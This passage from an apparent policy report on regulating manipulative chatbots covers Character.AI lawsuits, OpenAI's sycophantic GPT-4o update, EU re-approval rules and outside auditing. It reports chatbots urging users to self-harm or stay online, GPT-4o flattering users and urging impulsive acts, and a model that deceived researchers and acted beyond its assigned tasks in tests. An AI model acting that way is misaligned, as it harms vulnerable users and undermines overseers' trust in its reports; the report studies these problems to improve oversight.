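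The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools, so failing to give users a way to report incidents could become part of a case against a company. It's less clear how a court would classify a manipulative reply. A plaintiff's lawyer could argue that a chatbot's plea to stay online is a design defect, while the company could argue that it is a character's expression.

The court never resolved this. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended in October with a dismissal that bars her from bringing the same claims again. Three other family lawsuits against the company ended the same way. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't in the court record. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

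#### What the transcripts show

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the app encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and that its design puts engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

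The public version originally had many details blacked out. Kentucky filed a full version on 7 October, and *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes some of the evidence. In one transcript, a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and told them to starve themselves. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The filing also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

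If the transcripts are authentic, they are strong evidence that the chatbots wrote these things. The email is evidence that the company received at least one explicit warning, and messages like it should get top priority in triage.

But Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. A distressed teenager and an investigator testing the app's filters could receive the same reply, though it would endanger only the teenager. A few transcripts can't show how often such replies occurred on a service that, according to the complaint, had more than 20 million monthly users. They also don't show what the users did next. It remains unproven that the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries in these lawsuits, or that the design made such replies likely.

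#### What happens to the records

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for the app will receive users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The sale needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

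Keeping children's data from the buyer of Character.ai protects the children's privacy, but it also means the buyer will run the app without the records that matter most to investigators. The announcement does not specify who will keep those records. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for any buyer of the platform and its data. The court could still add protections when it approves the sale. Authorities that need the children's records as evidence should ask for a preservation order before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

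### Finding a pattern in many reports

A company with thousands of reports can also look for problems that no single case reveals. Drug regulators have long had to do this with reports of side effects, without knowing how many patients took the drug and felt fine. One method is to check whether a complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

The same method works for versions of a chatbot. In an invented example, a company has received 500 reports about its newest version and 3,000 about all the others.

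| | Mention pressure | Don't mention pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Other versions | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report mentions pressure:

(30 ÷ 470) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,940) ≈ 3.1

To allow for chance, the company calculates a 95% confidence interval. It takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.14, then adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/470 + 1/60 + 1/2,940), or about 0.45. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.9. Under a common rule in drug safety, a result counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. This result easily meets both conditions.

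A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the new version is three times as likely to pressure people. If the new version had 3 million users and the others had 2 million between them, the new version would have 10 reports of pressure per million users, which is lower than the 30 per million for the others. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link incident reports to data on how much people use each system.

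Publicity alone could have produced the signal. Before a newspaper article about "the chatbot that won't let you leave", the company might have had 480 reports on the new version, of which 10 mentioned pressure. The ratio would have been 1.04, which is not a signal. If the article then prompted 20 users to report pressure they would otherwise not have reported, the ratio would rise to 3.1 with no change in the chatbot's behaviour. Those 20 reports may all be true, but users of the older versions may have had the same experience and not thought to report it.

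Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If a broken login page in the new version led to another 1,000 reports, 30 of its 1,500 reports would mention pressure. That is 2%, the same as for the other versions, so the ratio would fall to 1.

Before acting on the signal, the company should remove duplicate reports, since several people may have reported the same viral screenshot. It should then recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the article. If the signal disappears, publicity probably caused it, although a very new version may have too few early reports to tell.

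The best check is to compare random samples of live conversations from the old and new versions, using the same classifier. Publicity affects who complains much more than it affects how often the chatbot pleads, though some curious readers may try to provoke pleas. If the new version pleads more, a trial with a holdout group can show whether the pleas harm users.

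## Deciding when an update needs fresh approval

When a company traces a harm to an update, it should also find out how the update passed its checks. OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation in May 2025, after it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's normal process. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and put that through four kinds of check:

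- automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality;
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves;
- safety tests;
- an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with other users'.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

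The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague impression, and it launched the model. Events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and completed it the next day.
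- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides paying compliments, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

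OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let volunteers try some models early.

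### Which check would have caught it

A bigger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a launch would not have helped either, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

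A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI had researchers studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Suppose the old version agreed with users' false claims in 10% of replies and the new one in 15%. By the formula for baseline tests, about 680 independent replies from each version would be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the real increase, but the increase became clear within two days of the release, so it was probably large enough for a modest test to detect.

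The testers' unease was also a warning. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated tests and A/B results than to that unease. That seems right in this case, but a company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would cancel many harmless ones. It could instead ask the testers what bothered them, write a few hundred prompts to provoke that behaviour, and run both versions on them before deciding.

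The need for a sycophancy test is easy to see in hindsight, but the next bad update may go wrong in a way that no test covers. Companies therefore also need to limit how many people an undetected problem can reach. If OpenAI had released the update to only 5% of users over that first weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the flattering version instead of 500 million.

### When EU law treats an update as a new system

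The AI Act requires re-approval only for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

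Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including a chatbot built to win votes, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The word "re-approval" can therefore suggest more independence than the law requires. The page does not yet include the changes made by the Digital Omnibus.

The definition exempts changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment. A second exemption covers systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Both exemptions give providers a reason to describe their future plans as broadly as they can. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), makes a similar point, calling the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. CERRE members including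 Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

#### System prompts and memory

Suppose a campaign rewrites its election chatbot's system prompt so that the chatbot finds out what each voter fears and keeps bringing it up. Its purpose is still to influence votes, so the second part of the definition doesn't apply. The first part applies only if the new prompt affects compliance, for example because the chatbot now poses a risk that the provider's risk management doesn't address.

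CERRE suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The campaign's prompt might not qualify, because the model could already talk about fear and the prompt only makes it do so more often. Guidance on persuasive systems should therefore also cover prompts that change a model's goals or tactics.

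Adding memory to the same chatbot is more likely to be a substantial modification, because it is a new function with new risks. The chatbot could use what a voter said about their family in March to pressure them in May. But if the provider had described and assessed the memory feature before the first release, adding it later would not require a new assessment. The exemption for systems that keep learning might also cover the chatbot's growing store of facts once memory is on.

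A trial can raise the same question as a release. CERRE points out that testing the campaign's new prompt on some voters could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a provider might have to assess the change before it had the trial's evidence.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The AI Office was still working on them in June 2026.

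None of this would have applied to the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose system and so never had a first conformity assessment to compare the new version with.

### When a signatory must update its model report

The Code of Practice comes closer to covering such updates, because signatories must revise a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been "materially undermined". The examples in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* include:

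- a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, for instance through further training or access to more tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or how companies build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss;
- evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before releasing the change. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the release. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the report up to 15 working days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

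A model report must include the system prompt, so changing the prompt makes the report out of date. That alone doesn't require the signatory to update the report. A friendlier greeting would not undermine the case that the model is safe, but an instruction to steer voters might. Adding memory can count as a change in the model's propensities or in how products use it. The signatory judges for itself whether a prompt or memory change is material.

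Even if the Code had existed in April 2025, it is unclear whether it would have stopped the GPT-4o update. Further training had changed the model's propensities, which is one of the Code's examples. Signatories must also consider risks to public mental health when they look for systemic risks, so sycophancy could be relevant. But OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had no sycophancy test to show otherwise. A company can't report a change it hasn't measured, so it should retest a model before deciding whether the change is material.

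A provider's duties depend little on whether it calls an update a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), any further development of a model by the same provider is part of that model's lifecycle, and the duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout.

Another company that changes the model, by contrast, generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses at least a third as much computing power as the original training. A start-up that trained a rented model to be clingier would use a tiny fraction of that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that modest extra training, far below that threshold, has quickly changed what a model can do. Computing power is an even worse guide to a model's influence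 on users than to its capabilities, since a few thousand examples of guilt trips might be enough to teach a model to plead with them.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to keep improving them, but a full application for every new version would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes, when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, according to both Ropes & Gray's account of the 2024 guidance and Ballard Spahr's account of the 2025 version.

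Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

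A plan for the companion app might look like this:

- **Planned changes:** monthly retraining to reduce factual errors, and changes to the wording of the system prompt. The plan excludes new reward signals, new commercial goals and new groups of users.
- **Method:** the company compares each new version with the approved one on manipulation, sycophancy and emotional reliance. It releases versions that pass to 5% of users first, and keeps the old version ready.
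- **Impact assessment:** the company explains how the changes could cause harm, separately and together. Better recall of facts, for example, might also make the app more flattering.

The wording of the first part affects which updates need a full review. If OpenAI had had a plan that allowed "further training", it would have covered the GPT-4o update. If the plan had instead listed the permitted reward signals, the update would have needed a full review, because it used user ratings as a new reward signal.

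#### Setting the pass mark

The plan also needs a rule for passing the test. A company could release an update unless the test finds a statistically significant rise in manipulation, or only if the test rules out a rise of a certain size. Suppose the approved version uses manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies, the largest acceptable rise is 2 percentage points, and the company tests 3,150 independent replies from each version.

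| Rule | Chance that an unchanged chatbot passes | Chance that a chatbot 2 points worse passes |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test finds a significant rise | 97.5% | 24% |
| Release only if the test rules out a 2-point rise | 80% | 2.5% |

The second rule is better for approval because a small test will usually fail under it. Under the first, a company can improve its chances of passing by running a smaller test, since a small test rarely finds anything. The second rule delays one harmless update in five, but doubling the number of replies reduces that to about one in 40.

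#### What doesn't carry over

Most chatbots don't go through anything like the FDA's first authorisation, so regulators have no natural opportunity to review the plan. A company can still write one and have somebody outside the product team approve it, but the company would be setting its own limits.

Medical devices also tend to have a narrower purpose than a general assistant, which people use for thousands of tasks. Doctors can check whether a device that looks for tumours was right, but people may disagree about whether an assistant's reply was manipulative. Change control plans should therefore work best for products such as the loan chatbot, where a reviewer can compare the recommendation with the cheapest suitable loan. A plan for a general assistant could cover a few measurable behaviours, but passing its tests would be weaker evidence of safety.

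### Four possible triggers

A rule can require re-approval on a fixed date, after certain types of change, when the product reaches a certain number of users, or when tests show that its behaviour has drifted. The GPT-4o update shows how differently these triggers would work.

| Trigger | Example | Would it have stopped the GPT-4o update? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The Code's six-monthly reports | Only if a review was due that week | A harmful version can come and go between reviews |
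| Type of change | The AI Act's substantial modification | Only if new reward signals were on the list | Minor-looking changes can have large effects |
| Number of users | China's thresholds for companion services | No, because ChatGPT was already huge | It ignores changes to a product whose audience is stable |
| Measured drift | Limits in a change control plan | Probably, if the test covered sycophancy | It misses harms that nobody measures |

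Measured drift is closest to what matters, but the company has to compare each version with the last one that passed a full review. Suppose an app changes every fortnight, and each update raises the rate of guilt trips by 0.3 percentage points. Over a year, the rate would rise from 8.8% to 16.6%. A test that compares each version only with the one before would probably never detect the rise, while a comparison with the approved version would probably detect it within a few months.

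CERRE proposes a similar safeguard for high-risk systems, a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. It also warns that the check would add to companies' costs.

The other triggers are useful for changes that a test of the product can't detect. If lonely people gradually replace casual users, the same replies may do more harm, and only a scheduled review would force the company to check. User numbers matter because a problem that affects one user in 10,000 would affect two people on an app with 20,000 users and 50,000 on one with 500 million. But a small app for recently bereaved people may need more scrutiny than a large one for planning holidays, so a user threshold shouldn't be the only trigger.

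The most sensible arrangement is to use the type of change to decide what happens before a release, and measured drift to decide whether the update needs a closer look. A yearly review and a few user thresholds can catch slower changes.

### Sorting six common changes

Companies need a quick way to decide how much checking each update requires. Three levels should be enough:

- **Notify:** record the change and tell users, along with any business that builds on the product.
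- **Retest:** run the baseline test, and release the change only if it stays within the limits.
- **Re-approve:** carry out a fresh assessment that includes likely effects on users, and have someone outside the product team make the decision.

The table applies these levels to a companion app or general assistant. It is a proposal and goes beyond what most current laws require.

| Change | Default level | Reason | When to be stricter |
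|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix, such as a clearer billing page | Notify | It does not affect the chatbot's replies | Retest if the wording appears when users try to leave or cancel |
| System prompt | Retest | A few words can change every conversation | Re-approve if the prompt adds a goal, such as longer sessions or more sales |
| Memory | Re-approve | It changes advice in ways that single-message tests miss | Already at the highest level; later adjustments need only a retest |
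| New weights | Retest | Training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change | Re-approve for a new base model, a new reward signal or a failed test |
| Advertising | Re-approve | The company gains a financial interest in what the chatbot recommends | Already at the highest level; add a study of what users buy |
| Opening to minors | Re-approve | Results from adults may not apply to children | Already at the highest level; check child-protection laws first |

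Opening the app to minors may need no new code, so a rule based only on technical changes would miss it. Yet it could be the most important of the six changes, because a plea to stay five more minutes that might only irritate an adult could keep a 13-year-old up until two in the morning.

Memory is a less clear case, but its first release deserves a fuller assessment than a retest because it can affect users over months in ways that a short test won't reveal. This applies even to a model like GPT 5.1, which did not become significantly more sycophantic with a memory profile in Jain and colleagues' study. After that assessment, the company can use a retest for smaller changes, such as storing facts for 60 days instead of 30.

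Updates that change the model's weights are the hardest to classify. Requiring re-approval every time would be safer, but companies that retrain often might respond by combining many changes into a few large updates, which would make it harder to find out which change caused a problem. A retest is a reasonable default if it covers the whole product and failing it has consequences.

### Objections to re-approval

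#### It could delay safety fixes

If OpenAI had needed to wait two weeks for approval of its Sunday-night prompt change, millions of people would have kept getting flattering replies in the meantime. CERRE warns that defining "substantial modification" too broadly could discourage companies from improving their products.

An emergency procedure would solve most of this problem. A company should always be free to restore the last approved version. It should also be free to release an urgent fix immediately if it records the reason and retests the product within, say, three days. The retest matters because fixes can backfire, as the instruction to put customers first did with GPT-5.1.

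Because some companies would be tempted to call every change urgent, the procedure for urgent changes should cover only those that remove or restrict a behaviour, and a fix should expire after a week if it hasn't passed the retest.

#### It could be too expensive for small companies

A start-up that updates its companion app every fortnight makes 26 changes a year. Suppose 14 are wording fixes, 11 need a retest and one needs re-approval. The retests can be mostly automated. If the re-approval includes an experiment with human participants, similar to the one costed earlier, it could cost about £23,000 before bonuses and fees, which is a lot for a company with €2 million in turnover.

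Regulators can reduce the cost without dropping the requirement. The Code already lets small and medium-sized signatories write less detailed reports. CERRE explains that, under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on the parts the change doesn't affect. Regulators could also fund shared test prompts and trained judges, so that start-ups don't each need their own.

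When a small company rents its model, the provider may replace it with a newer version, which can change the app's behaviour even though the company has done nothing. The company can't retest a change it doesn't know about, even if it can afford the tests. Model providers should give notice of new versions and keep the old ones available long enough for their customers to run tests.

#### It could become a paperwork exercise

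Companies may learn to write vague plans and choose tests they know they will pass. The Code leaves room for this because signatories set their own risk limits. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories also don't have to publish much about their assessments. But it adds that they must set the limits in advance, which makes it harder to change the limits when a launch is approaching.

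The GPT-4o update passed several kinds of test, so even a process that looks thorough may not catch a problem. A company should record how often its checks delay, change or stop an update. If 40 updates in a row have passed without being delayed or changed, the checks may be too easy, or engineers may be fixing problems before the formal test. The record should therefore include those earlier fixes.

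Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

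The decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would block a launch over flattery, because the reported problems were deception and unauthorised actions. OpenAI also had less to lose because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. A harder test would be a model that users love and that makes more money but fails only on sycophancy.

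## Checking the company's account from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its 2025 estimate that an update had made ChatGPT respond much better to people in distress. OpenAI held the conversations, defined what made a reply undesirable and decided how to count such replies. The estimate may well be right, but a company that would lose money from a bad result also decides how hard to look for one. Regulators, auditors and researchers therefore need ways to test what the company reports.

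### Four levels of access

If the start-up behind the pleading companion app announces that its latest update has fixed the problem, outsiders can test that claim only as far as their access allows.

Anyone can test the public product by opening an account, chatting for a while, typing goodnight and seeing what happens. This tests the whole product, including the system prompt and any filters. One recorded plea to stay would prove that the fix was incomplete, and might be enough to enforce a rule such as China's ban on prolonging a conversation after the user asks to leave. Seeing no pleas is much weaker evidence that the fix worked. If the app still responded to 8.8% of goodnights with a plea, a tester who said goodnight 20 times would see none about one time in six.

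Many developers also sell access to their models through a *programming interface*, which lets other software send messages directly to the model. Researchers can use it to send thousands of messages to the old and new versions in an afternoon, so it is the quickest way to repeat a baseline test from outside. They can also build their own chatbot on the model and recruit people to talk to it, as Velez and colleagues did, which measures efficacy without the developer's help. But these methods test the model and not the app, so they will miss the pleading if it comes from the start-up's system prompt.

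Company data can show how often real users received pleas, whether teenagers received more of them, and whether a holdout group slept better. This evidence is weaker if the company selects the data, so an auditor should draw the sample. The auditor can also test whether the logs are complete by secretly having conversations with the app and checking that they appear. If the auditor has 200 conversations and the company leaves out a random 2% of its logs, the chance that all 200 appear is under 2%. This test works less well if the company removes only its worst conversations, because the auditor's may not be among them.

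Auditors can learn from staff and internal records what the company was trying to do and what it knew. Chat transcripts would not reveal a target for session length, or a test that the company ran and then concealed. The public knows that expert testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. An auditor with the power to interview staff could have found out anyway. But records are poor evidence of how a chatbot behaves, and employees who expect auditors to read their messages may write fewer of them.

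| What the company claims | Least access that can test it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The app lets people leave when they ask | Public product | How often it fails |
| The new model is no more manipulative than the old one | Programming interface | Whether the app's prompt or memory changes this |
| Fewer than 1% of users receive a plea | Company data | Whether the logs are complete |
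| Users are no worse off | Company data from a trial with a holdout group | What happened to people who quit and can't be reached |
| Nobody set out to keep users online longer | Staff and internal records | Intentions that nobody wrote down or admits to |

### Asking the same questions every week

A single outside test goes out of date with the next update. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that researchers should put the same questions to chatbots every day or week and keep the answers. They give four reasons why one-off audits fall short:

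- **Dynamic:** replies vary at random, and companies change models and system prompts without always announcing it.
- **Ephemeral:** replies often disappear, and nobody can go back to ask last year's chatbot a question that nobody asked it then.
- **Embedded:** filters, search tools and other software surround the model, so two services built on the same model can behave differently.
- **Personalised:** memory and settings give different users different replies.

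Their own project, AI Watchman, automatically sends the same queries on hundreds of social and political topics each week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 may have become much more likely to refuse requests about Israel in August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion. Its refusal rate returned to normal the following week.

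The shifts don't prove that OpenAI told its models to avoid the news. Metaxa and Engler think they may reflect internal policy decisions, but accept that the data can't prove a cause. OpenAI could have adjusted a filter for an unrelated reason and then corrected it, or the shifts could be due to chance. A project that tracks 300 topics and flags any change that would occur by luck one time in 20 will raise about 15 false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. Israel and abortion are in the news so often that some of those alarms would coincide with a headline.

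To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need OpenAI's record of what it changed and when. The probing is still useful because an investigator can use it to identify which week to ask about. Without the probing, a change that lasted seven days would probably have left no public trace.

Refusals are also easier to count than manipulation. Most people can agree whether a chatbot declined to answer, but the AI judge in Google DeepMind's experiments often disagreed with human raters on hard cases of manipulation. A weekly test for guilt trips would need the same validated definitions and fixed judge as a company's own baseline test, and it would need to use whole conversations instead of single questions.

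Cost also limits outside checks. Metaxa and Engler found that each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats to give a reliable result. Running 300 prompts 20 times each on five chatbots every week takes 30,000 queries a week, or about 1.6 million a year, in one language. Even that may be too few to detect a small rise in a rare tactic, because repeats of one prompt aren't independent. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer cheaper research access, and universities and foundations to share the infrastructure.

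### Test accounts have no past

Personalisation is the hardest of the four problems to get around. A new test account has no history. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made several models more sycophantic, so a tester with a new account could find a chatbot frank even if it flatters someone who has confided in it every night for a year.

Researchers can give a test account an invented history. For example, an AI model could play a lonely widower for three months and then start asking the chatbot about his savings. But Google DeepMind's chatbot manipulated simulated users much more often than real ones, so testing with an invented user may make a chatbot look worse than it is. Testing with an account that has no history may make it look better than it is, and there is no good way to tell how far the two errors cancel out.

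Data donation lets outside researchers use real chat histories instead of invented ones. Besides sharing their histories, volunteers could ask their own chatbot a fixed set of questions, once with memory switched on and once with it off. Comparing the answers would show how the chatbot's knowledge of each person changes the advice they get.

Asking users to donate conversations works badly for studying rare problems, even if people with worrying conversations are willing to volunteer. Anthropic found severe reality distortion in one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, 38 donors with 50 conversations each would contribute one or two cases in total.

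*Secure access* handles rare cases better. The company, or a third party, keeps the conversations on a protected system, and researchers send their analysis to it and get back only checked totals. Statistical offices already let researchers study tax and health records this way. An approved team could compare how much the AI flatters users with a year of stored memories and users with a week, across millions of people who would never have donated their conversations. Because long-term users differ from new ones in other ways, the team would still want results from a randomised trial before attributing any difference to memory.

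As with Anthropic's summaries, researchers who can't read the conversations may not notice when they have sorted them wrongly. A third party would be a better host than the company, because a company that runs the system itself can see what the researchers are looking for and decide what data to load.

An auditor using both methods could look up donors' chats in the company's data, with their consent, and check that the bad ones are there too. Planted conversations alone leave that question open.

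### What EU law requires of ChatGPT

A company can refuse to share its data unless the law gives somebody a right to it. The EU's law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold represents 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026).

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine*. It was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A companion app with two million European users is far too small to qualify, even if those users are very attached to it.

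#### When the duties start

The published deadlines for OpenAI differ by more than a month. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the company until the end of November, and The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) gives it until the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

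November can't be right because it is only three months after the designation, so the Commission's date is the one to use. The exact day the additional duties start depends on when OpenAI received its notification, and the Commission doesn't give that date. In early December 2026, then, the duties have not yet started.

#### Whether conversations without a search are covered

The European Commission's own pages don't settle this. In its full press release, the Commission designates ChatGPT by name, calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and makes no exception for the chat function. The Commission also says it gains powers to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

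Specialists disagree about whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA also covers its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* relays a Politico report that the designation largely doesn't cover conversations. On that reading, the DSA applies when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when they discuss with it whom to vote for.

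Some evidence supports the narrow reading. The roughly 159 million monthly EU users that OpenAI reported are users of search. Euronews (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that an earlier count did not cover "ChatGPT use as a whole". The Commission has also designated parts of services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, and Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* reports that WhatsApp's designation applies only to public channels.

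The parts of those services are easier to tell apart than ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT can search the web in the middle of a conversation. Someone might talk about a break-up for an hour, ask for a counsellor nearby, and then go back to talking about the break-up. Under the narrow reading, the law's strongest protection would apply only during the search, for about a minute. The broad reading makes more sense because the risks to assess include effects on mental wellbeing, but it is not yet established law.

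The answer matters more for manipulation than for most other risks. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, believes the strongest duties miss risks connected to the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design. She asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules cover them. The Commission had not published the decision when The Next Web reported her remarks in early September.

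#### Risk assessment and audit

OpenAI will have to assess the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to minors, wellbeing, fundamental rights and elections, and take steps to reduce them. The DSA requires a new assessment at least once a year and before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This is the closest EU platform law comes to requiring re-approval for ChatGPT, although OpenAI does the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to launch the feature.

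An independent auditor then checks each year whether the company has met its duties. The company must publish the assessment and the audit report, but can remove confidential parts. The first platforms covered were designated in April 2023 and published their first audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in about March 2028.

#### Access for researchers

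Under Article 40, *vetted researchers* can request data that the company doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or how well the company reduces them. They apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

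Researchers studying manipulation could use Article 40 to ask OpenAI how many replies were flagged as sycophantic before and after an update, or to ask for the results of a trial. If the narrow reading of the designation prevails, OpenAI could respond that most of those replies are unrelated to search.

Unvetted researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service. On a social network, that covers millions of posts. Almost everything people do on ChatGPT is private, so the same right gives researchers much less to study there.

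Advertising should become easier to check. OpenAI must publish a searchable collection of the advertisements it shows, so an outsider could find out which payday lenders advertise to Europeans. Researchers would still have to test ChatGPT's answers to learn whether those lenders' money affects its recommendations.

#### Fines

The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. By July 2026, the European Commission had listed three fines: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress.

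These cases took 19 to 28 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. If the Commission opened a case against ChatGPT in January 2027 and worked at that speed, the fine would come between August 2028 and May 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the version at issue, so investigators would need to secure the old model and its logs early. The Commission has already ordered other companies to keep evidence, including TikTok in December 2024, over the Romanian elections, and X in January 2025.

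Regulatory pressure can also work faster than a fine. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later.

### Who chooses the auditor

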